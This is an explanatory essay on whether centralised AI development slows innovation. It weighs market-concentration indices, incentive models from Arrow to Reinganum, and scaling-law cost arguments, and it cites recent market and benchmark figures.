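# Does centralising AI development reduce creativity and progress?

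## What centralisation means and how concentrated AI is now

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of the machinery those systems depend on has only one supplier in the world. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how this concentration affects progress. One worry is that a company with a profitable product gains less from replacing it than an outsider would. Another is that fewer independent developers will make fewer separate attempts at a hard problem. The usual reply is that training a leading model is so expensive that perhaps only very large organisations can do it. Some people want fewer developers for safety reasons, whether or not progress suffers.

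Part of this dispute is over evidence, much of which comes from older industries and may not apply to AI. But much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things. Centralisation, in the broad sense, means placing decisions about AI development in the hands of a few companies or a state. That covers at least four situations, and a person can reasonably welcome one and fear another.

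### Four kinds of centralisation, three kinds of progress

The most familiar situation is one with few frontier developers, the organisations that build frontier models (models among the most capable at a given date). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, identifies the largest as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). With so few developers, a few managers decide which ideas get a full-scale trial.

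Having few suppliers is a separate problem from having few developers. Every developer needs chips and data centres, so a company that controls one of those inputs has power over every developer, however many there are. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several competing models can depend on the same cloud provider or chip maker. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier uses this control to keep rivals out of a market that depends on what it supplies.

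People also use "centralisation" to mean restricted access to the best models. A developer can release an open-weight model, publishing its parameters (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can download, run and adapt it. Or it can keep the parameters private and let customers use the model over the internet on terms the developer sets. Marciniak notes that those terms can limit which research customers may do. The number of developers does not determine access, since a sole developer might give its model away and twenty developers might each keep their best one for their own staff.

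The last form of centralisation is a single state-directed project, which some people have proposed on safety grounds. Much of the economics of monopoly deals with companies protecting their profits, but a government project might have no profits to protect, and it would have no domestic rival. Evidence about dominant companies therefore applies to it only partly.

"Progress" also has several meanings. It can mean the rate of invention, which is how fast new methods and capabilities arrive. It can also mean the variety of invention, which is how many distinct approaches researchers are pursuing at once, or its spread, which is how soon and how cheaply other people can use the results. These can move in opposite directions. A rich monopolist might improve one method very quickly while work on the alternatives declines, and cheap copies of last year's model can reach millions of people without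 anyone inventing anything. Anyone who claims that centralisation helps or harms "innovation" therefore has to say which of these they mean.

### From chips to applications

Building an AI model begins with chips. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors, called accelerators, and specialist manufacturers make them, above all TSMC in Taiwan. Printing the finest circuits requires an extreme-ultraviolet lithography scanner, which only ASML makes. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside it and supplies data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into a working unit.

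These units go into data centres, whose owners either use the processing power ("compute") themselves or rent it out as a cloud service. Developers use compute first to train a model, which means running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters until its outputs improve, and then to run the finished model for customers. The product is often a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build applications such as coding tools or customer-service software.

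Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It estimates that OpenAI, which began the AI boom, used only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply at that time. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on those five companies for the compute they use. Some of the five build competing models.

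Some companies work at several stages of the AI supply chain, so it is less like a chain than the name suggests. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications, which economists call vertical integration. This can make a service cheaper and more coherent, but it can also make leaving expensive for a customer whose data and staff skills have grown up around one company's products. Companies linked by supply can also be linked by investment. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) ran monthly web searches for 36 model developers and used a language model to extract from over 13,000 documents who supplies, funds or owns whom. They found an investment link between Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months in which the two appeared together, and a supply link in 39 of those months.

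### Measuring concentration

To compare markets as different as memory chips and chatbots, economists need one scale. The usual choice is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. It runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a single firm. Four firms with 25 per cent each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so if one of the four grows to 70 per cent and the others shrink to 10 per cent each, the index rises to 5,200, even though there are still four firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, which is easier to picture.

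US antitrust agencies consider a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger that adds more than 100 points is likely to increase market power. The agencies' 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold for high concentration from 2,500 to 1,800, and lawyers still cited those guidelines as current in Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

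*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper, has the most complete set of measurements for AI. It covers the whole supply chain on this scale, with values as of July 2026.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms giving the same HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
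| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Concentration rises steadily with distance from the user. Models and cloud, the two layers that get most of the public debate, are only moderately concentrated by the agencies' standard, while the steps in making a chip are far above that range. The upstream figures are, if anything, too low, because Akimitsu leaves out small firms when a source groups them together. The 8,100 for packaging, for example, is TSMC's 90 per cent share squared. There is no full index for accelerators, but one firm sells about 86 per cent of them, and that share alone would contribute nearly 7,400 points.

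Further up the supply chain, China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, for an index of 9,804. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep rise in its price would barely make chips more expensive. Losing the supply altogether would stop production, which is the danger Akimitsu stresses. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. An antitrust authority can do nothing about these restrictions, and very little about a foreign company with a unique machine.

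Cen and colleagues find the same ordering by counting ties between companies instead of sales. On the 10,000-point scale, compute and hardware score about 540 and models about 360. These scores are low because a deal with a tiny start-up can count as much as one with a giant, and the researchers expect that weighting by revenue would raise them. They also find that concentration has increased since 2023, even as more companies have entered the network. Their searches started from model developers, so they cover chip makers less thoroughly.

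The model layer looks quite different when measured by country. Akimitsu's index for the nationality of frontier developers rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure is provisional because it rests on 23 models released up to July, but the rise was already visible in 2025, the last full year. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 frontier models and American ones 68, and those two shares alone give an index of roughly 4,000. Concentration by country has little bearing on competition, because companies in the same country can still compete fiercely. It matters much more for a state-directed project, because two governments have nearly all the relevant developers within their jurisdictions.

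### Usage, revenue and model counts

The model layer's concentration by firm depends heavily on what one counts. Akimitsu's index of 1,150 is based on the number of tokens (fragments of text a few letters long) handled through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Counting the frontier models that each developer released gives an even lower index, about 490 in 2025.

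Concentration is much higher when measured by revenue. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* puts Anthropic at 31.4 per cent of language-model revenue in the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI at 29.0 and Google at 12.1. Squaring and adding all the listed shares gives about 2,075, well over the 1,800 mark. The same calculation using the firm's monthly user figures gives about 1,605, and the order at the top is different. Meta has a billion users but only 1.4 per cent of the revenue, while Anthropic earns the largest share of revenue from 65 million users.

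Price explains most of the gap. If one company handles 20 per cent of all tokens at six dollars a unit and its rivals handle the other 80 per cent at one dollar, the expensive company takes 60 per cent of the money. Closed models, whose parameters stay private, did cost at least six times as much per token as open ones in 2025, according to figures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading US laboratories handled 23 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, although their absolute usage was still growing. Akimitsu's count for the same month gives Chinese open-weight models about 66 per cent. Yet China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

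OpenRouter also covers an unusual part of the market. Its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and its data leaves out companies that buy directly from a developer. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* warns that its figures do not describe the whole market and that tokens do not measure users or spending. The 1,150 is therefore the least reliable number in the table above, and it is probably too low for the market as a whole.

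The definition of the market matters just as much. Hwang, a reporter for DigitalToday, describes a tally by The Information in which OpenAI and Anthropic take 89 per cent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups. Even if the two split that share equally, the index would be near 4,000. But the tally leaves out Google and Microsoft, and in the wider market measured by Counterpoint Research, OpenAI and Anthropic hold about 60 per cent. Among open models alone, the trend is away from concentration. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that smaller developers' share of usage on the model-sharing site Hugging Face rose from 20 per cent to more than half.

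Each of these figures suits a different part of the question, and none is the single true measure of concentration. Revenue pays for the next round of training, so revenue shares are probably the best guide to who can keep pushing the frontier. Usage is a better guide to spread. Model counts come closest to measuring variety, but they measure it poorly, because ten developers who all refine the same design add little variety.

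### From concentration to market power

Market power is the ability to keep prices up or rivals out, and a high concentration index does not prove that any firm has it. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 2019 that a firm may hold a large share simply because it is more efficient, and that what matters is why concentration rose. Akimitsu agrees and adds that a large share gives a firm little control over price where rivals can enter easily or buyers are powerful. National totals can also mislead. Research that Akimitsu cites found that product-market concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally.

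The caution applies much less to lithography than to models. Nothing can replace an ASML scanner, so lithography's index of 10,000 does reflect a bottleneck. But newcomers have entered the market for models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the index for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent and the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 per cent within 18 months. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, using the old threshold of 2,500, but it is still highly concentrated by the current one. It is also fairly contestable, meaning that rivals can displace the leaders. Prices have fallen, and the leading companies have kept changing. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek once the saving was large enough.

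A low index can also mislead, because a dozen model developers that rent from the same few cloud providers, which fill their data centres with one company's chips, are less independent than their market shares suggest. It is also unclear whether the present structure will last. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sketches four futures for the market, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. The frontier laboratories collect the profits investors expect only if models stay distinctive and expensive to build, while chip and compute suppliers do well in all four futures.

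## The case that concentrated control slows invention

### What a central planner cannot know

The oldest version of this argument predates AI and is about knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked whether one authority should plan an economy or many people should each plan their own part. A single authority would need many facts that exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in different people's heads. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are leaving half empty this week, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle.

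These people cannot simply send what they know to head office. Head office works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place or quality, even when the difference matters to the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, and that he could learn from prices what he needed to know about everyone else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without knowing why it became scarce.

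Hayek described monopoly as a halfway house between central planning and competition, so he meant the argument to cover dominant companies as well as ministries. The argument fits a large AI laboratory fairly well, because managers there, rather than an internal market, divide compute among research teams, and they see a summary of each experiment but not the hunches of the person who ran it.

But Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might command scientific knowledge better than anyone else, though somebody would still have to choose the experts. Much of what a frontier laboratory needs to know is scientific knowledge. Hayek was also writing about making the best use of existing resources, not inventing new ones. His argument is therefore stronger for applications of AI, where a hospital clerk may know exactly which task is worth automating, than for the design of the next frontier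 model.

Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, apply Hayek's ideas to the models themselves. They think all-purpose models from a few big companies limit innovation, and propose using thousands of specialised models instead. "Judge" models would assess what each specialist does well, and a "router" would send each query to the most suitable one. Most of the team work for Martian, a company with a commercial interest in routing. Their scheme would give small developers a way to reach customers, but it would still centralise control, because whoever runs the router would decide which developers get any traffic.

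### Exploring and scaling

In *How Progress Ends* (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that decentralised systems are better at exploring new technologies and bureaucracies are better at scaling them up. When the goal is clear, a central authority can set targets, compare factories and punish slackers, but with a new technology it has nothing to compare against. In his account, countries need both abilities and stagnate when they keep institutions that suited an earlier stage. Frey bases this on a long span of history that includes the Soviet Union, Japan and Silicon Valley.

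So in Frey's view, a centralised system may still make very good progress for decades if there is a known method to scale up and refine. The effect of centralisation on AI therefore depends on whether researchers already have such a method or are still looking for one.

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Frey argues that AI researchers are still searching for the right methods. Many observers have concluded that a few "national champions" should build AI, because it has improved mainly through more compute and data. Frey calls this belief "seductive—and mistaken". Large language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024, yet by Frey's account they scored only about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of reasoning, while leaner methods passed 20 per cent. Frey notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,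 thinks human-level AI may need "several more innovations". Frey expects those to come from more people experimenting, but thinks China and the United States are both moving away from this. China's government steers licences, credit and contracts towards politically reliable conglomerates. In the United States, non-compete clauses discourage engineers from leaving to found rivals.

One of Frey's arguments has little to do with centralisation. Frey writes that a language model trained on the texts of 1633 would reproduce the view that the Sun goes round the Earth, because such models default to the consensus. That may be a fair criticism of language models, but it would apply equally if a thousand companies made them.

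### Ten attempts or one

There is a simple piece of arithmetic behind the preference for many explorers. Suppose that each approach to a hard problem has a probability p of working, and that n teams each try a different one. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each team has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten teams succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The same calculation applies to an inventor seeking money for an odd idea. If each funder has a 10 per cent chance of saying yes, the inventor has about a 65 per cent chance of getting the money by asking ten funders, compared with 10 per cent if a single state office is the only one to ask.

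All this depends on the teams being independent. If the ten teams have the same training, read the same papers and pursue the same design, they will tend to fail together. Let r be the correlation between any two teams' results, and suppose for simplicity that all ten succeed or fail together with probability r and are otherwise independent. The chance of at least one success is then 0.10r + 0.65(1 − r). It falls to 38 per cent when r is 0.5, to 21 per cent when r is 0.8, and to 10 per cent, the same as for a single team, when r is 1.

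Ten attempts also cost more than one, so a fixed budget can fund either one attempt well or ten poorly. Suppose spending the whole budget on one approach would give it a 50 per cent chance of success. Splitting the money ten ways is still more likely to produce at least one success if each small project has a chance of about 7 per cent or more. That may be realistic for a new mathematical idea that a few people can test on modest equipment, but not if nothing works below some very large minimum of compute.

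A large organisation could run ten approaches itself and pass results between the teams faster than rivals would, but it might not let the approaches stay different. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist of Meta's research laboratory and now chair of the start-up AMI Labs, discusses this with James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (2026). LeCun says that a laboratory whose managers influence its scientists too much will get only the results it expected. In terms of the formula, a single set of managers raises r. This is plausible, but LeCun bases it on his own career rather than on measurement, and r can also be high among rival companies that watch each other closely.

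### Does a monopolist want to invent?

Even managers who know which approach is best may prefer not to pursue it. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 from its present product and could earn 130 with a better one. The invention is worth only 30 to the monopolist, because the new profit replaces the old. An outsider has no profit to replace and gains up to 130. If the research costs 50, only the outsider will pay for it.

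This is the replacement effect, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) sets out its assumptions. The outsider gains the full 130 only if the invention is "drastic", meaning so much better that the old technology no longer holds down its price. With a smaller improvement, the outsider earns less because customers can go back to the old product. Arrow showed that the monopolist still has the weaker incentive if the invention lowers the cost of making the same product and competing firms earned no profit from the old method. He also assumed that nobody could compete with the monopolist, even with the new technology.

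Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that last assumption in 1982. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant bid for a patent, and the higher bidder gets it. Suppose the patent covers a modest improvement. If the entrant wins, the two firms compete, and the entrant earns 60 and the incumbent 40. If the incumbent wins, it remains a monopolist and earns 130. The entrant will therefore pay up to 60 for the patent, while the incumbent will pay up to 90, the difference between 130 and 40, so the incumbent wins. This happens whenever a monopoly earns more than the two competitors would earn together, here 130 against 100.

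The threat of entry triples the incumbent's incentive to develop the same invention, from 30 to 90. Of that 90, 30 is the value of the better product and 60 is the value of keeping the entrant out. The threat can therefore make a dominant firm spend heavily on research, but much of the spending may be defensive, and the market ends up with one firm where it might have had two. If the invention is drastic, the incumbent loses its advantage over the entrant, because an entrant with the new technology could earn as much as the monopolist and would bid as much.

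Gilbert and Newbery's result holds only under fairly strict conditions. The bigger spender must be almost certain to win, the patent must block every other way into the market, and the incumbent must face no competition in the old technology. Research seldom meets these conditions. Jennifer Reinganum changed the model so that spending raises the chance of a discovery without guaranteeing it. An incumbent then keeps earning its 100 until someone succeeds, so hurrying only ends those profits sooner. If the invention is drastic, the incumbent invests less than its challenger. In *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) concluded that the incumbent will win the patent "less often than not", and that economists need to worry much less about lasting monopoly.

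Gilbert accepts this for drastic inventions. But when the old technology is still a close substitute for the new one, there are plausible examples where the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the entrant. As a rough rule, outsiders have the stronger motive to pursue radical, uncertain inventions, and incumbents to pursue modest, predictable ones. Frey drew much the same distinction from economic history.

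These economic models are difficult to apply to AI, partly because Arrow was writing about cheaper production, while AI companies mostly sell new products. A monopolist can sell an old product alongside a new one, charging more to customers who will pay for the better version, and may earn more this way than an entrant selling only the new product. The paper *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that this can reverse Arrow's result. His result holds if each new AI model makes the last one unsaleable, but it may not if customers keep buying the old model at a lower price.

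Gilbert finds that competition generally strengthens the motive to invent when the inventor has exclusive rights, but generally weakens it when rivals can develop the same thing themselves, because the gains are then spread over more firms. An AI laboratory that expects others to match its method within months has less reason to fund the research. The ease of copying is probably the most serious theoretical objection to the view that more competition means more invention in AI.

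A leader can also be so far ahead that competition hardly matters. In some models of patent races, a follower that drops too far behind gives up, and the leader can proceed as if it were alone. Gilbert compares this to a sailing race in which the leading boat needs only to block the others' wind. In these models, adding weak competitors does not change the leader's pace. In other models, the leader instead eases off, relying on what it has already learned, while the follower spends more to catch up.

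Theory allows so many outcomes that the question has to be settled with evidence. Gilbert reviewed the studies available by 2006 and found that they somewhat favoured competition. He found modest support for the idea that large firms gain more from better production processes, since they can apply a saving to more output. For new products, he found little evidence that monopoly helps and some evidence that competition does.

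### Who holds the view in 2026

People who make this case about AI today mostly argue from openness or politics, and rarely from Arrow. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, whose Laude Institute supports open AI research, objects to private companies acting as gatekeepers. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading work only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories. Universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI but can now hardly get access to the systems built on them. He contrasts this with the internet, which grew because its designers let anyone build on it without asking. In *The AI frontier is closing*, Heath (2026) reports the same worry from a meeting the institute held in San Francisco, where researchers talked about talent, compute and data becoming concentrated in a few closed laboratories.

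Konwinski also gives an example from 2026, when Anthropic adopted a policy under which it could silently degrade its product's answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. It withdrew the policy after researchers complained. The example shows that a developer can use its control of access to hinder rival research. Complaints can still reverse such a policy, but only if users find out about it.

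Konwinski wants a research commons, shared by universities and companies, with enough compute to work at the frontier. Konwinski admits that even a rich commons would have less money than the largest private laboratories, but scarcity might push its researchers towards new designs that those laboratories overlook. This is more a hope than a finding, and it fails if even the cheapest useful experiments cost more than the commons can afford.

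LeCun objects mainly to secrecy, and the objection applies to closed research however many developers there are. LeCun and Manyika discuss publication as a way for scientists to avoid fooling themselves, and LeCun says that in industrial laboratories an idea can rise through the hierarchy and look amazing because nobody has tested it. He also says that "the more secretive you become, the more you slow yourself down" and that "nobody has a monopoly on good ideas." LeCun has a commercial stake too, since AMI Labs is betting that language models are not the route to human-level AI.

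In a speech at the United Nations, LeCun argued that people will soon get most of their information through AI assistants, so they need a diversity of assistants for the same reason that they need a diverse press (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). LeCun's remedy is Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world train one shared model by exchanging parameters, keep their own data, and then adapt the model for their own countries. That would spread access and control widely, but it might do less for variety in research, because everyone would start from the same base model.

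Stanford HAI's *Open weight models aren't enough* similarly argues that "radical innovation depends on open science". Without published research, even people with access to open weights can build only on what a handful of companies choose to disclose.

Adam Thierer argues against state control of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as "a discovery process" in which firms try out competing ideas and customers show which ones work. Under public ownership, he argues, officials would have to choose which firms deserve support and which technical solutions to develop. He was responding to proposals that included Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the public to own half of the big AI companies. In September, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman made the same case against a bill from Sanders and Representative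 Greg Casar, in the institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

These critics would not agree on a policy. Konwinski asks for public investment in the commons, and LeCun wants governments to give their academics and companies an incentive to join Tapestry. A state-funded laboratory that published all its work would address many of their complaints, but it would involve officials in the kind of choice that Thierer thinks they make badly.

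### Frey's AI figures a year later

Frey's September 2025 article has more numbers about AI than the other statements of this case, so it is easier to check. Some of it is already out of date.

The ARC comparison has fared worst. François Chollet designed the ARC tests around puzzles that a system has never seen, so that it cannot rely on memorised answers. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and puts the system into small game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. That spring the best models from the large laboratories scored very poorly. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post by ddxgz, reported 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, against a human baseline of 100.

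By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software, which lets a model keep notes as it goes (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With a different set-up, called a provider adapter, it scored 99.9 per cent (EconoTimes, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100 per cent with an adapter. ARC is therefore no longer an example of a test that large companies' models cannot pass. The results also count against LeCun's remark at the United Nations that language models are smart only in coding and mathematics, although a small game is much simpler than the physical world that LeCun mostly has in mind.

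Small teams also improved greatly over the same period. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, and that the best scored 24 per cent at a compute cost of 20 cents a task. A year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent, and four teams passed 85 per cent, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). All the winning solutions are open source and can run offline. Frey was therefore right that lean methods could still improve a great deal, but wrong to expect large models to stay behind them.

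We can't tell from these scores whether the gains came from exploration or scale. OpenAI may have gone from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent by enlarging what it had, by finding something new, or both. If it found something new, exploration mattered, as Frey says, but it took place inside one of the world's most heavily funded laboratories. The small teams' success is also ambiguous, because entrants can build on open-weight models that large companies paid to train.

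Some of Frey's market figures are out of date. The article gives the alliance of Microsoft and OpenAI about 70 per cent of the commercial market for language models. In Counterpoint Research's revenue figures for early 2026, Anthropic and Google alone held 43.5 per cent, which leaves at most 56.5 per cent for OpenAI and Microsoft together. Technical leadership also changes hands. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook a Google model at the top of one widely used index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Leading developers under this much pressure resemble Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent, whose rival is close enough to make research worth paying for, more than Arrow's secure monopolist.

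If the replacement effect is slowing invention anywhere in AI, it is more likely to be doing so in chip design than in the market for models. Frey put Nvidia's share of the specialised processors for training language models at about 92 per cent, and by mid-2026 one firm still sold about 86 per cent of AI accelerators.

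## The case that frontier AI needs scale

Ten teams working on a problem are better than one only if each can afford a proper attempt. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that in modern industry, mostly large firms can. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that an industry of many small firms, each earning just enough to survive, is a poor source of new technology. Research can take years and often fails, and somebody has to pay for it long before it earns anything. A large firm with healthy profits can pay for it, survive a few failures and hire the best people.

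Schumpeter also thought that firms need patents, secrecy, long contracts or some other protection from imitators before they will risk money on a distant return. He compared these protections to the brakes on a car, which allow people to drive faster. He expected that another firm's new product would eventually destroy any monopoly.

Schumpeter's argument combines size with safety from competitors, but a company can have one without the other. The history of language models supports him more on size than on safety from competitors. Researchers at Google, which had ample profits from search, invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) recounts how the rise of those models nevertheless took Google by surprise. OpenAI, a much smaller outsider, took the lead. But OpenAI needed far more compute than it could afford,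 so it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to attract investors. By late 2024, Microsoft had put in nearly $14 billion.

### More compute, less error

The AI version of Schumpeter's argument starts from an unusually regular relationship between compute and error. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes and measured their "loss", a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. When they balanced model size and data to suit the compute available, the loss followed a power law:

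L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the compute used in training and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the model's vocabulary. The pattern held as compute grew about a hundred-million-fold, and the model's exact shape made little difference.

Because the exponent is so small, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4 per cent, and lowering it by a tenth takes about eight times the compute. But the improvement is predictable, which is rare in research. Korinek and Vipra point out that this makes paying for a bigger model less risky for a company.

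The formula cannot hold for ever, because no model can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version, L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), in which L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Estimates of the exponent α depend on how researchers treat this floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. For large models, it reports only about 0.032 when the fitted curve is allowed to bend. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor can make the exponent look less than half its true size.

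Loss is also an awkward measure of what people care about, because cutting prediction error by a few per cent might make a chatbot only slightly better or give it a decisive commercial advantage. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues that a model's economic value can show increasing returns to scale even while its error shows diminishing returns. In their theory, customers judge a model against its rivals, so a small lead can be worth a lot.

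### Paying once, copying for almost nothing

A developer pays once to train a model, however many people use it. Korinek and Vipra also count a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each use and a low running cost for each answer. Copying the trained parameters to another data centre costs almost nothing, though the chips needed to answer customers' questions do cost money. If training costs $2 billion, that is $200 per customer for a company with ten million customers and $20 for one with a hundred million. If four companies each train much the same model, they spend $8 billion between them.

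*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with chips and staff the biggest items. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. At those two growth rates, a comparable leading run would cost between $1.8 billion and $5.6 billion in 2026. This extrapolation is rough because developers publish little about the cost of individual runs.

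A laboratory's total compute bill is much larger because it also covers experiments and serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, almost all for computing.

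The companies that own the data centres spend even more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion of capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the year, and some Wall Street forecasts for 2027 exceed $1 trillion (The Daily Upside, *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*, 2026). Much of this money pays for cloud services and other products, so these totals are a poor guide to the cost of becoming a frontier AI developer.

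These four companies come close to Schumpeter's picture because they have profitable older businesses to draw on. But their spending has exceeded some of those profits. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

### Could one firm take the market?

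Korinek and Vipra take seriously the possibility that only one developer will survive if costs keep rising like this. They begin with economies of scale, which come from spreading the cost of training over more customers, and economies of scope, which come from using one model for many jobs. The same model can plan a holiday, check code and give health advice, so a company that already serves one market can enter another cheaply.

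Large companies also have an advantage in getting data and researchers. Google and Meta can train on their users' videos and posts, while a newcomer has to rely more on the open web, where about 79 per cent of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's web crawler by 2024. Developers can make up for a shortage of data by training on text that other models generate, but this requires more compute. Skilled researchers like to work where there is plenty of compute and other skilled researchers, so new laboratories have to pay extra to lure them away.

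Economists say that a market "tips" when such advantages build on one another until one firm has nearly all of it. Korinek and Vipra note that in many digital platform markets, firms competed fiercely and lost money for years before one or two survivors began earning monopoly profits. They see a "growing force towards natural monopoly" in AI. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower cost than several. If training costs rise faster than the market grows, fewer developers can cover them.

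Reassuringly, AI lacks the strong network effects of those platforms. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. User feedback does help improve a model, and Zhang and Zhang find that it can tip the market to one firm if a developer learns from new data faster than its old data goes stale. Otherwise, several firms can coexist, but each has to keep investing because every advance by a rival makes its own model less valuable.

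Korinek and Vipra are more worried about a feedback loop that social networks did not have, in which the laboratory with the best internal model can use it to build the next one sooner. If further progress does not get harder too quickly, the leader will pull further ahead with every generation. The case for scale then becomes a case for one winner, because a runner-up with just as much money could still fall behind.

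So far, though, the market has become more competitive. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, and users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 per cent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

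Later figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, show the same thing. Its brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and that prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 per cent. Over three years, the number of developers with a model that nobody could beat at its price rose from two to eight, though developers usually held that position for only a few months. The OECD still expects the risks to competition to grow, mainly because a few companies control the chips and the cloud.

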